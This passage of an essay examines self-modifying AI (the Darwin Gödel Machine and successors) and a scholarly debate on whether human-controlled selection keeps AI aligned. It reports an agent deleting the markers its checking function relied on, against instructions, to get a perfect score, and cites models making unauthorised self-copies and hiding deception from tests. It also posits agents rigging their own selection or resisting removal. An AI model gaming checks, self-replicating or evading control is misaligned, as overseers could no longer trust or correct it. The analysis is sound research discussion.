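3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well enough.
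5. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, whatever its score.

The last step is a minimal criterion, and on one benchmark only 51% of children met it. The archive never discards an agent, so scores affect reproduction only through the choice of parents. For that, the system gives each agent a weight:

**weight = s / (1 + n), where s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5)))**

Here, a is the share of benchmark tasks the agent solves, and n is the number of its children that can edit code. The value of s rises steeply as a passes 50%. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. Only agents with a perfect score are ineligible.

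Suppose the archive holds three agents:

| Agent | Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |
| B | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| C | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |

B is the best coder, but C is almost three times as likely to be the next parent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues call the division by 1 + n a novelty bonus. It only makes an agent less likely to be chosen as a parent the more working children it has. Unlike the score in novelty search, it doesn't compare what agents do.

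### Gains and controls

The team ran the DGM for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of reported problems to fix in real Python projects, and Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages. On SWE-bench, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the share of tasks solved rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language models are now old, so the comparison between versions is more informative than the scores.

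Each control removed one part of the design. The Polyglot figures here come from a subset of the tasks, and the first agent solved 14.0% of that subset.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent writes every child | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

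The archive appears to matter most. When the system kept only the latest agent, a bad edit did lasting harm, but the full DGM could return to an earlier agent. It could also continue from a weak one. Twice in the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent, a child scored below its parent and still led to a better agent, much as low-scoring robots can be stepping stones to one that solves a maze.

The comparison is not quite even, because a full DGM run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while a run without the archive or without self-improvement cost about $10,000. Three runs of the full DGM on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but the team gives no standard deviation for the controls.

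Most of the changes were ordinary engineering. For example, the DGM gave its agents a tool for replacing a single passage in a file, and had them make several attempts and choose the best. Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue that such improvements are general because they still help when a different language model runs the evolved code. The SWE-bench agent clearly supports this, since it solved 59.5% of tasks with a newer model, compared with 19.0% for the first agent. The support from the Polyglot agent is much less clear, because its advantage over the first agent shrank to 1.3 and 1.2 points with two other models.

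### An agent that disabled its own check

In a separate experiment, the team used the DGM to reduce a fault in the language model. When given a long log, the model sometimes wrote as if it had used a tool when it had not. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

To detect this, the agent's code added markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. A checking function searched the model's own text for these markers, since their presence there meant the model was imitating a tool call. The agents could not see this function while they modified themselves. The maximum score was 2.

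One agent reached this maximum after only two modifications in its line of descent. It removed the markers from the logging code, although its instructions said not to change them. The function then found no markers and reported no imaginary tool calls, but the fault remained. Another agent partly solved the problem and scored 1.67, so a ranking by score would put it below the agent that removed the markers.

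Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that agents gamed the score more often when they could see the checking function. Hiding the function was not enough to prevent this, because it relied on a log written by code that the agents could edit. Removing the markers can spread because it raises the score of only the agent that does it and any descendants that inherit the edited code. The earlier trick of deleting the answer files helped every candidate equally.

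### Scoring an agent by its descendants

The DGM assumes that an agent that is good at benchmark tasks is also good at writing improved children. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by measuring how well the DGM's score predicted the best result among an agent's descendants. It found weak correlations of 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot.

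Their own system, the HGM, judges a parent by its clade, which is the agent together with all its descendants:

**clade score = tests passed by the clade / tests taken by the clade**

Suppose agent X passes 6 of 10 tests, and its two children pass 4 and 5 of 10. Agent Y passes only 4 of 10, but its two children pass 7 each. X is the better coder, but its clade score is 15/30, or 50%, and Y's is 18/30, or 60%. The HGM draws a plausible success rate at random for each clade, and the agent with the highest draw becomes the parent. The draws vary more for clades with few test results, so a new lineage can be chosen even if its clade score isn't the highest.

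The clade score predicted descendants' success better than the DGM's score, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.63. To keep the comparison fair, Wang, Piękos and colleagues left out the tests most closely tied to the result they were predicting. The correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. Without that weighting, the gap narrows on SWE-bench, to 0.51 against 0.41, and widens on Polyglot.

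The HGM and the DGM started from the same agent, which solved 40% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks. The HGM reached 56.7% and the DGM 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The difference in computation was larger, at 517 processor hours for the HGM and 1,231 for the DGM, but it was not due only to the selection rule, because the HGM also stops testing weak agents early and runs many steps in parallel.

The new rule is designed to select for evolvability, which novelty search favoured only as a side effect. It also lets an agent benefit when the children it writes game the benchmark, because their false passes raise its clade score and make it more likely to become a parent again.

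### Agents that edit how they improve

In the DGM, the step that proposes improvements is fixed and designed for coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this step part of the agent's editable code. Each hyperagent contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself.

One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. After 100 iterations, the hyperagents' median accuracy on new papers was 71%. It was 0% when the original meta agent had to write every child, mainly because the first task agent gave its answers in the wrong format and this meta agent rarely fixed it. A version of the DGM that people had adapted to the task reached 59%, which was not significantly different from the hyperagents' result.

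The evolved meta agents were also useful on a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. The team gave them the original task agent to improve, and after 50 iterations the median gain was 62 percentage points, compared with zero for the original meta agent. Some hyperagents had built a tool for tracking scores across generations and a memory for lessons from earlier attempts.

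The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that, in limited settings, self-modifying agents can improve how they produce later improvements. It finds that no study has yet established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

In their main experiments, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did not let hyperagents change how the system picks parents or tests children. They say that keeping these parts fixed makes the system more stable and safer. They also report preliminary work on improving the parent-selection rule automatically.

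*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets the tests change instead. Its evaluators evolve with the agents they score, but the objective can change only between set periods called epochs. This allows the system to improve at writing papers and proofs, which no fixed benchmark can score directly. It outperformed a version of the HGM on coding, where correct answers exist. The University of Cambridge's announcement, *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), calls the work preliminary.

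Evolving the evaluators raises the same problem as evolving the rewards would in POET. When nobody can check the agents' work directly, whether the agents still serve the designer's purpose depends on how the system selects evaluators. If it favoured evaluators that gave high scores, agents and evaluators could evolve together until the work scored well without serving that purpose.

### A language model decides what is interesting

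The other use of language models is to choose tasks. An agent in a rich world can always find something new to learn, such as laying the same cutlery in a slightly different order. A novelty formula like POET's can't distinguish worthwhile differences from trivial ones.

In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) used a language model to judge what is interesting. They reasoned that people often write about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on their text should have learned the difference.

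OMNI trains a single agent on many tasks. It gives each task a weight based on learning progress, which is how much the agent's success rate has recently changed. It then tells a language model what the agent can already do, asks which other tasks are interesting, and multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001. If 15 interesting and 90 boring tasks showed equal learning progress, this filter would cut the boring tasks' share of training from 86% to 0.6%.

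The team tested OMNI in three simulated worlds: Crafter, a simplified Minecraft; BabyAI, a grid of rooms and objects; and a realistic kitchen. In Crafter, they counted 15 tasks as interesting and added 90 repetitive ones, such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs.

| World | Tasks chosen at random | By learning progress | By OMNI |
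|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting and repetitive tasks (105) | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks only (15) | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI (1,364) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Kitchen (unlimited) | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In the kitchen, the language model invented the tasks and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had completed them. The other two methods had to use randomly generated tasks, most of which were too hard. The kitchen result therefore shows that the model can suggest feasible tasks, but not whether it can also judge which tasks are interesting.

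*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) goes further and uses a language model to write the code for each new environment. For each new task, the model's input includes only a small batch of related tasks from the archive, because the whole archive would not fit. A second check then compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive to determine whether it is novel, surprising or worthwhile. This resembles novelty search, but uses a judgement instead of the average distance.

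### Human text as an anchor

A language model that judges how interesting results are could in principle anchor a search to things people care about without anyone having to list them. The designer writes a short prompt, and the human habits of judgement that the model absorbed from text fill in the rest.

The best evidence for this is a comparison with an ideal judge. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues replaced the language model's classification of tasks with their own, and this version of OMNI performed almost the same as the original in Crafter and BabyAI. The language model also worked when the boring tasks in Crafter were combinations or renamed versions of interesting ones.

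This shows that the model's judgments agreed with those of a few researchers on simple tasks in small worlds, when it was given instructions and examples the researchers had written. It is harder to tell whether its judgments would agree with people's on tasks that nobody has seen before, which an open-ended search is supposed to produce.

Zhang, Lehman and colleagues expect that any model of interestingness will show flaws once a system optimises against it. If they trained a task generator to produce tasks that the judge rates as interesting, for example, it might learn to produce tasks that only sound interesting. They propose correcting the judge with regular human feedback, which would make the process depend on people again.

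Even a perfect judge of interest would be a limited guide, because people find many harmful things interesting. A new way to break into a computer could easily count as novel, surprising and worth learning. The prompt would have to include a separate question about harm.

Human text also influences the DGM, though less visibly, through the language model inside each agent. This model stays the same while the surrounding code changes, so its trained habits carry over to every generation. But such habits did not stop the agent that removed the markers from ignoring an instruction.

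### What self-modification gives the agent

A DGM agent writes its own children, so it strongly influences the transmission term of the Price equation. It doesn't directly control the selection term, because separate code decides which agent becomes a parent and when. An agent can get more descendants only by scoring well or, in the HGM, by having descendants that score well, so h in the earlier notation is still zero.

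| System | What the agent can change | What decides which agents reproduce | What scores the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | Its tools, prompts and workflow | Fixed formula based on score and number of children | Fixed benchmark |
| HGM | The same | Fixed rule based on the clade's test results | Fixed benchmark |
| Hyperagents | Also its method of improving itself | Fixed formula in the main experiments | Fixed tests |
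| OMNI | Its network weights, through training | Nothing, since there is only one agent | Rewards from the world, or from code by a language model |

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) similarly divides the DGM into parts that change (the agents' code and the archive) and external resources (the language model, the code repositories and the test results).

The boundary is less secure in practice than it appears in the table. The markers were part of the test, but they were located within the agent, which could edit them. A designer who wants to keep control of selection has to protect everything the score depends on, including the logs.

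### If agents controlled more of the loop

Zhang, Hu and colleagues point out that the outer loop is itself code, so a coding agent could in principle edit it. If the system tried each new selection rule in a separate run and kept the rule that produced the best coders, a designed criterion would still select among the rules. But an agent that could edit the rule for its own lineage could favour itself. Suppose B in the earlier example raised its own weight from 0.1 to 10. Its chance of selection would jump from 24% to 97% without any improvement in its coding. Its children would inherit its code, and if that code made them favour themselves too, the behaviour would spread. The outer loop would still choose every parent, but the designer would no longer determine what it rewarded.

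Agents that could start their own copies would make h positive. At present, a DGM agent writes a child only when the loop calls it, and a run of 80 iterations produces at most 80 new agents. If one agent could copy itself once per iteration, and its copies did the same, there would be 128 of them after seven iterations. Benchmark scores would affect their numbers only if higher-scoring agents were also better at copying, or if the designer deleted the lower-scoring ones. The main thing preventing this now is the sandbox, an isolated environment with limits on time and resources. Hyperagents also have no general access to outside networks.

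Making agents pay for their own computing would also change selection. Researchers currently pay for every agent, good or bad, and testing one on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, or nearly $6 per task. If agents instead had to cover their own costs and customers paid $10 for each solved task, an agent that solved half its tasks at $6 per attempt would lose $1 per attempt on average and eventually run out of money. An agent that solved only 30% at $2 per attempt would gain $1 on average and stay in business, despite being the worse coder.

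Customers would still have some influence, because they would decide what to pay for. But an agent could stay solvent by overstating its results or by using computing power without being charged. If agents could spend their surplus on running more copies of themselves, any inherited behavior that raised income or cut costs would spread, whether or not a customer or designer wanted it. Researchers disagree about how close AI development is to these conditions.

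## Whether human-set selection keeps AI values tied to human purposes

People still decide which AI systems to build, release and keep running. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that these decisions protect people less than they might think, because competing companies and armies cannot choose freely. His paper started a dispute that reached the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in 2026. All sides accept that AI systems could become dangerous if they copied themselves and competed without human control. They disagree about how near that point is and how much human selection protects people before then.

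### Competition between developers

Hendrycks applies Lewontin's three conditions to AI. Systems differ because people build them for different purposes. New systems resemble earlier ones because developers adapt old versions, reuse training data or imitate rivals. Some designs spread further than others. This part of the argument is sound, but the same conditions hold for dog breeding, so they do not determine which traits will spread.

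His argument for that needs a second premise, that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He defines selfishness as behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. This definition is broad enough to cover a program that automates a task and leaves a worker unemployed. Evidence that selection favours selfish AI in this sense is therefore not yet evidence that it favours AI that resists shutdown.

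Hendrycks also names more specific traits that could help a system spread. A system can gain users by being useful or by only seeming useful. It can last longer if switching it off would disrupt its owner's business. An agent that only has to avoid getting caught has more options than one that must never break the law, so it will sometimes earn more.

Suppose two firms each run half of all AI agents. Firm A copies only agents that obey the law, and its fleet grows by 10% a year. Firm B copies agents that avoid getting caught, and its fleet grows by 20% a year. After ten years, Firm B's agents make up 70% of the total. Both firms still control their agents, and people have chosen every copy, so h in the earlier notation is zero throughout. But the market has selected among the firms, and therefore among their criteria.

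Hendrycks sees little use in separating artificial selection from natural selection, because a developer who selects for whatever keeps the company competitive is passing competitive pressure on to the AI systems. On this view, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". He adds that critics who call this pressure weak have to argue that AI systems will adapt slowly, with few different agents and little competition. His first philosophical critics instead questioned what the pressure favours.

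### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. They object that Hendrycks starts from these minimal conditions, which breeding also meets, and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody with foresight chooses.

To separate the two, they use Godfrey-Smith's idea of Darwinian spaces, which treats evolution as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. One dimension is how faithfully offspring copy their parents, and another is how far success depends on an individual's own features and not on accident. Boudry and Friederich add others, on which AI development looks quite unlike a textbook case:

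| Dimension | Textbook Darwinian evolution | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large redesigns |
| Source of changes | Undirected mutation | Engineers who can partly predict the effects |
| Inheritance | From a few parents | Also from rival products |
| Selection | Nobody with foresight | Developers, customers and regulators |

They consider selection the most important of these. Even if all variation were random, intelligent selectors would change what the process favours.

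Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this test house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich regard AI systems as clearly domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with other models. The temperament of domesticated animals depends on what their breeders select for. Many breeds of dog are gentle because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, while some fighting dogs are vicious because people bred them to be. An army could domesticate a lethal weapon in the same way, so Boudry and Friederich warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe".

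They use aviation to show that competition can favour safety. Airlines compete on their safety records, and Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of the security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing. In the example of the two firms, if fines cut B's growth to 5% a year, its kind of agent would make up 39% of the total after ten years instead of 70%.

The aviation example works because crashes are hard to hide. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is more opaque than an aircraft and has many more uses, which makes it harder for regulators to list the possible failures in advance. They reply that breeders improved crops and animals for centuries without understanding genetics, and that ignorance of the mechanism does not make selection blind. That is true only of traits a breeder can observe, because he cannot select against a trait he cannot see, even if he fully controls mating.

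### Breeding for intelligence

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in PNAS about "evolvable AI", meaning AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. In the abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, as in domestication. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment, which corresponds to what Boudry and Friederich call going feral. Müller, Szathmáry and Steels think that current research is heading toward AI that evolves without control, but unlike Hendrycks, they do not claim that this is already happening.

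They are also less confident than Boudry and Friederich that selective breeding would keep AI tied to human purposes. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, farmers selected for traits that did not affect their control over an animal's reproduction. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may help a system deceive people and escape control.

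The Price equation shows why the link between the two traits matters. Suppose a developer has four models and copies the two with the highest ability.

| Model | Ability | Controllability, if unlinked to ability | Controllability, if linked to ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Average of all four | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Average of C and D | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

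If ability and controllability are unlinked, selecting for ability raises it and leaves controllability the same. If abler models are harder to control, the same selection lowers controllability from 2.5 to 1.5, which the developer never wanted. The developer could instead select on the sum of the two traits, but in the linked case every model scores 5, so selection favors none of them and ability stops rising. A company under competitive pressure would be tempted to give controllability less weight.

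In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry denies that the traits are linked in this way. People have selected chess programs for strength for decades, and programs that beat every grandmaster are no harder to control than their predecessors. He argues that a desire for dominance must come from direct programming or thousands of generations of blind selection.

The chess example shows that a program can become more capable without becoming harder to control, at least for a program that only chooses moves. It is weaker evidence about general-purpose agents, whose abilities may include writing code and predicting what an evaluator will notice. Still, an agent needs both the ability to evade control and some tendency to do so, and breeding for benchmark scores directly favours only the ability. Whether it also favours the tendency depends on whether evasion ever improves the score.

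Neither side thinks the danger begins only at human-level intelligence. The announcement from Szathmáry's institute gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence. Boudry agrees that the debate focuses too narrowly on that threshold in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), another version of his essay, published in Quillette.

### Many human selectors

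Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also doubt that anyone controls selection across the whole industry, which looks to them "less like husbandry and more like ecology". In a passage that Boudry quotes, they point to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, copy and modify. Even if the original developer selects for obedience, an online platform may keep the versions that hold users' attention, and attackers may keep those that are good at breaking into computers.

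Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Countless farmers and dog owners produced crop varieties and dog breeds without a central plan, and the dog breeds diverged because their owners' tastes differed. A variety of selectors should therefore make it less likely that all AI converges on one selfish type. He accepts that people may breed AI for harmful purposes, but he attributes that harm to human intentions, as with addictive cigarettes.

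Differences in selectors' tastes work against a trait that suits only some of them, but do little against a trait that helps a system last whatever its purpose. Hendrycks had already described such a trait by imagining two AI systems, one easy to switch off and the other so entangled in daily operations that removing it is inconvenient. Suppose half of all office assistants are of each kind. Every year, owners drop 30% of the removable ones and 10% of the entangled ones, and replace them with copies of assistants still in use. After five years, 78% of assistants are entangled, although no owner wanted an assistant that was hard to remove.

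People can make every choice in a selection process and still spread a trait that none of them values. Darwin called this unconscious selection. Boudry and Friederich themselves describe it as an intermediate case, which Darwin used to lead his readers from deliberate breeding to nature's blind selection. Boudry is right that selection by many people is not the same as blind selection, but his reply does not rule out this intermediate case.

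### Judging systems by their behaviour

Boudry condensed his essay into a commentary for PNAS. In *Reply to Boudry*, published on 2 July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong because people will have to judge complex AI "phenotypically", by what it does rather than how it works. Such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures.

If a system fails disastrously in one task out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. In a million tasks after release, the same system would fail about 100 times.

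In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that breeders have always judged animals by outward traits, and that they produced dogs for millennia without knowing anything about genes. He concedes that this carries some risk. The risk is larger for AI than the comparison suggests, because a dangerous dog can attack only the people near it, whereas a company may run thousands of copies of one model, all with the same fault.

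More testing helps with rare failures, but much less if a system behaves differently when tested. Boudry and Friederich suspect that using such deception to explain AI selfishness is circular. An AI that hides its selfishness from evaluators must already be selfish, they say, so hiding cannot explain where the selfishness came from. A Darwinian explanation would require deception to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it.

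Ofria's experiment in Avida meets much of this demand on a small scale. His programs had no motives, yet his rule for deleting fast copiers favoured programs that copied slowly only when tested. He could correct the fault because he could independently measure what he wanted to control. The programs copied themselves, so the experiment does not show that the same would happen if a breeder made every copy.

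Harris models the breeder scenario mathematically, with humans controlling the fitness function throughout. He supposes that a program's fitness is the sum of its genuine usefulness and its success at deceiving evaluators. A program that scores 8 for usefulness and 4 for deception then has a fitness of 12 and does better than an honest program that scores 10 for usefulness.

Harris proves that average fitness converges to the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, whose own descendants are all exact copies. Under those conditions, selection favours deception as well as usefulness, assuming that deception adds to fitness. The model leaves out communication between AI systems and any adjustment to how people behave. Harris suggests replacing human judgement with objective criteria, such as performance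 on a well-defined computational task. An automatic check may not be objective enough, however, because an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine beat one by deleting the markers that the check relied on.

Boudry doubts that current language models deceive anyone in the relevant sense. He thinks they imitate deceptive people in their training text, much as a model can write a declaration of love in a romantic story. A moth has a stake in the false eyes on its wings because they affect how many copies its genes leave. He says a deployed model has no such stake because its propagation does not depend on whether it fools anyone.

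This is hard to reconcile with his earlier essay, where he says that deception seems to reduce a model's fitness because AI companies retrain models that show it. If companies act against the deception they find, then a model's future does depend on whether people find it, and deception reduces its fitness less when it goes undetected. The earlier essay is more convincing on this point. It describes real selection against deception, but that selection is limited by how well companies can detect it.

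### Whether the Darwin Gödel Machine is moving towards an ecosystem

The April paper cites the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code, as an example of research "edging closer" to an ecosystem scenario. The paper stresses that the process improves the agents' coding ability as well as their benchmark results, and the agents use that ability to write the next generation.

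Boudry replies that people chose the benchmarks, that benchmark success largely determines which agents become parents, and that no agent reproduces on its own. He is plainly right about reproduction, so the system is a breeder scenario.

In a breeder scenario, however, humans both set the selection criteria and control reproduction, and the Darwin Gödel Machine protects the control over reproduction better than the criteria. The agent that deleted the markers got around the criteria but gained no control over reproduction. Agents can therefore move away from their designers' purposes without moving closer to an ecosystem scenario.

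### Values that nobody specified

In *Position* (2026, first released in 2025), Sheth, Wehner and colleagues argue that designers of open-ended AI do not specify values as objectives, and that values instead emerge from the system's dynamics and can change over time. This claim does not depend on whether selection is blind.

Sheth and colleagues describe the second problem formally. An observer at time *t* estimates how badly a future product of the system will conflict with human values, and approves the product if the estimate is no higher than a threshold ε. The approval gives no lasting assurance if a still later product conflicts with those values by more than ε. This formal description does not show that the failure will happen, and they acknowledge that it does not follow from their definition of open-endedness alone.

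Their evidence includes reports about OpenClaw, an AI agent. In one, an agent set up a nightly job that added instructions to the file governing its behaviour, and nobody noticed the drift for two weeks. Such a change can happen without selection. It would count as value pressure only if the new instructions caused agents that had them to leave more copies. Otherwise, if someone copied the altered agent, the change would belong to the transmission term of the Price equation.

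The claim that designers specify no objective is too broad. Sheth and colleagues include systems that evolve agents and environments together, but POET, one such system, has an explicit, fixed reward for walking. Even novelty search, which has no target, depends on a designer choosing which behaviour to measure.

The claim is much stronger for traits that a criterion does not measure. In Chromaria, creatures lost the ability to plant themselves once their reproduction no longer depended on it. In the mazes, novelty search kept robots that stopped in new places, regardless of how they got there. A designer can keep a disposition in a population by making reproduction depend on it, but only to the extent that the test can detect it. This limit also applies to ordinary training towards a fixed goal, but it is more serious in open-ended search, which keeps producing behaviour that the designer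 had no chance to consider when writing the test.

Dogs are a favourable example for Boudry and Friederich because people who wanted gentle dogs could watch how each dog treated people and breed from the gentle ones. Gentleness was itself the selection criterion. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench measures only software repair, so honesty affects the result only if it helps or hinders the repair. If it does neither, selection on the benchmark will not preserve it, and the agents' honesty will depend on the unchanged language model inside them and the edits they make around it.

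### Copying is not yet evolution

Experiments have shown that current AI systems can copy themselves. In their July reply, Müller and colleagues cite 2025 work by Pan and colleagues, in which systems did so without explicit instruction, and 2026 work by Air and colleagues, in which language models exploited security weaknesses to make unauthorised copies. They add that this copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution", though it could allow a transition to the ecosystem scenario. Neither side in the dispute reports a population of AI systems that has spread outside human control and then changed through selection.

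In the earlier notation, these results mean that h could be greater than zero. Evolution also requires heritable differences that affect copying. A thousand exact copies of a model may use a lot of computing power, but the selection term is zero for every trait because none varies. Boudry and Friederich make the same point about computer viruses, most of which spread without mutating and so are at best a marginal case of natural selection.

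Suppose instead that every agent runs the same model but keeps its own file of notes, and that half the files contain a note that leads an agent to make 20% more copies per round than agents without it. If new copies receive the file, agents with the note make up 86% of the population after ten rounds. If each copy starts with an empty file, the note disappears with the agents that hold it.

Such differences could arise faster in AI than in organisms. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) mentions Continual Harness, an agent that revises its own prompt, skills and memory during a continuous run. According to the announcement from Szathmáry's institute, AI could also inherit what it learns and improve by design, without waiting for useful random mutations.

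It is unclear how many generations dangerous traits would need to evolve. Boudry speaks of thousands in one essay and millions in another. Tierra suggests that simple exploitation can appear much sooner. With some 375 programs in memory and about 800 instructions per copy, one generation takes roughly 300,000 instructions, so parasites that appear within three million instructions need only about ten generations. But a single changed bit was enough to create a parasite in Tierra, so this speed is weak evidence about the unified drives and instinct for self-preservation that Boudry has in mind, which might take far longer to evolve.

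### Thresholds and precautions

Rana and Singh think that regulators cannot act on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into a test. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" of five properties. Tierra and the Darwin Gödel Machine show how it might work:

| Property | Tierra | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Starts its own copies | Yes | No, the outer loop requests each child |
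| Passes on lasting changes | Yes, in program code | Yes, in agent code |
| Has a source of variation | Mutation and copying errors | Edits by the parent agent |
| Faces selection | Competition for memory and processor time | Benchmark scores |
| Can act on outside systems | No | Only within the limits of its sandbox |

Counting how many properties of an evolving population a system has would be a poor guide to its danger. Tierra has more of these properties than the Darwin Gödel Machine, which lacks self-copying. But Tierra's programs cannot run outside it, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents can write ordinary software. Rana and Singh intend their assessment to supplement existing tests of capability and deception.

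They also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records, which would list changes to prompts, memories, tools, reward models and merged models. Their conditions for release include a ban on agents that acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. Developers would have to sign each variant of an agent, keep the power to revoke it, run it in a sandbox, log its risky actions independently and test in advance that it shuts down. These conditions are specific enough to audit, but they do not define how much variation or persistence is too much, and a developer who ignores the rules will not keep honest records.

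Müller, Steels and Szathmáry go further and call for central human control over AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete". They argue that partial control favours whatever evades it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose 10,000 feral copies exist, 100 of them with an inherited trick for hiding, and defenders remove 99% of ordinary copies in each purge but only half of those with the trick. The first purge leaves 149 copies, about a third of them with the trick. If these multiply back to 10,000 in the same proportions, a second purge leaves about 1,740, and 96% of them have it.

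Boudry accepts that feral AI would be hard to eradicate, but expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently. Domesticated AI systems would help to hunt the feral ones. He also points out that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. This offers some reassurance about extinction, but parasites can do great harm without wiping out their hosts, and the defence would depend on the domesticated systems being trustworthy.

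In their PNAS reply, Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle. They argue that because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome in the range of expert opinion. Boudry objects that forgoing a technology also harms people, and cites opposition to nuclear energy and to Golden Rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. A rule that considers only the worst forecast would block almost any technology that seriously alarmed even one expert.

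Boudry nevertheless supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. Such a ban may prevent little useful work, because that work rarely seems to require an agent to copy itself. In Cicala's digital soup, programs solved more tasks when the system did the copying for them. Strict limits on breeder systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine would prevent more useful work, because selection in those systems produces the better coding agents that people want.
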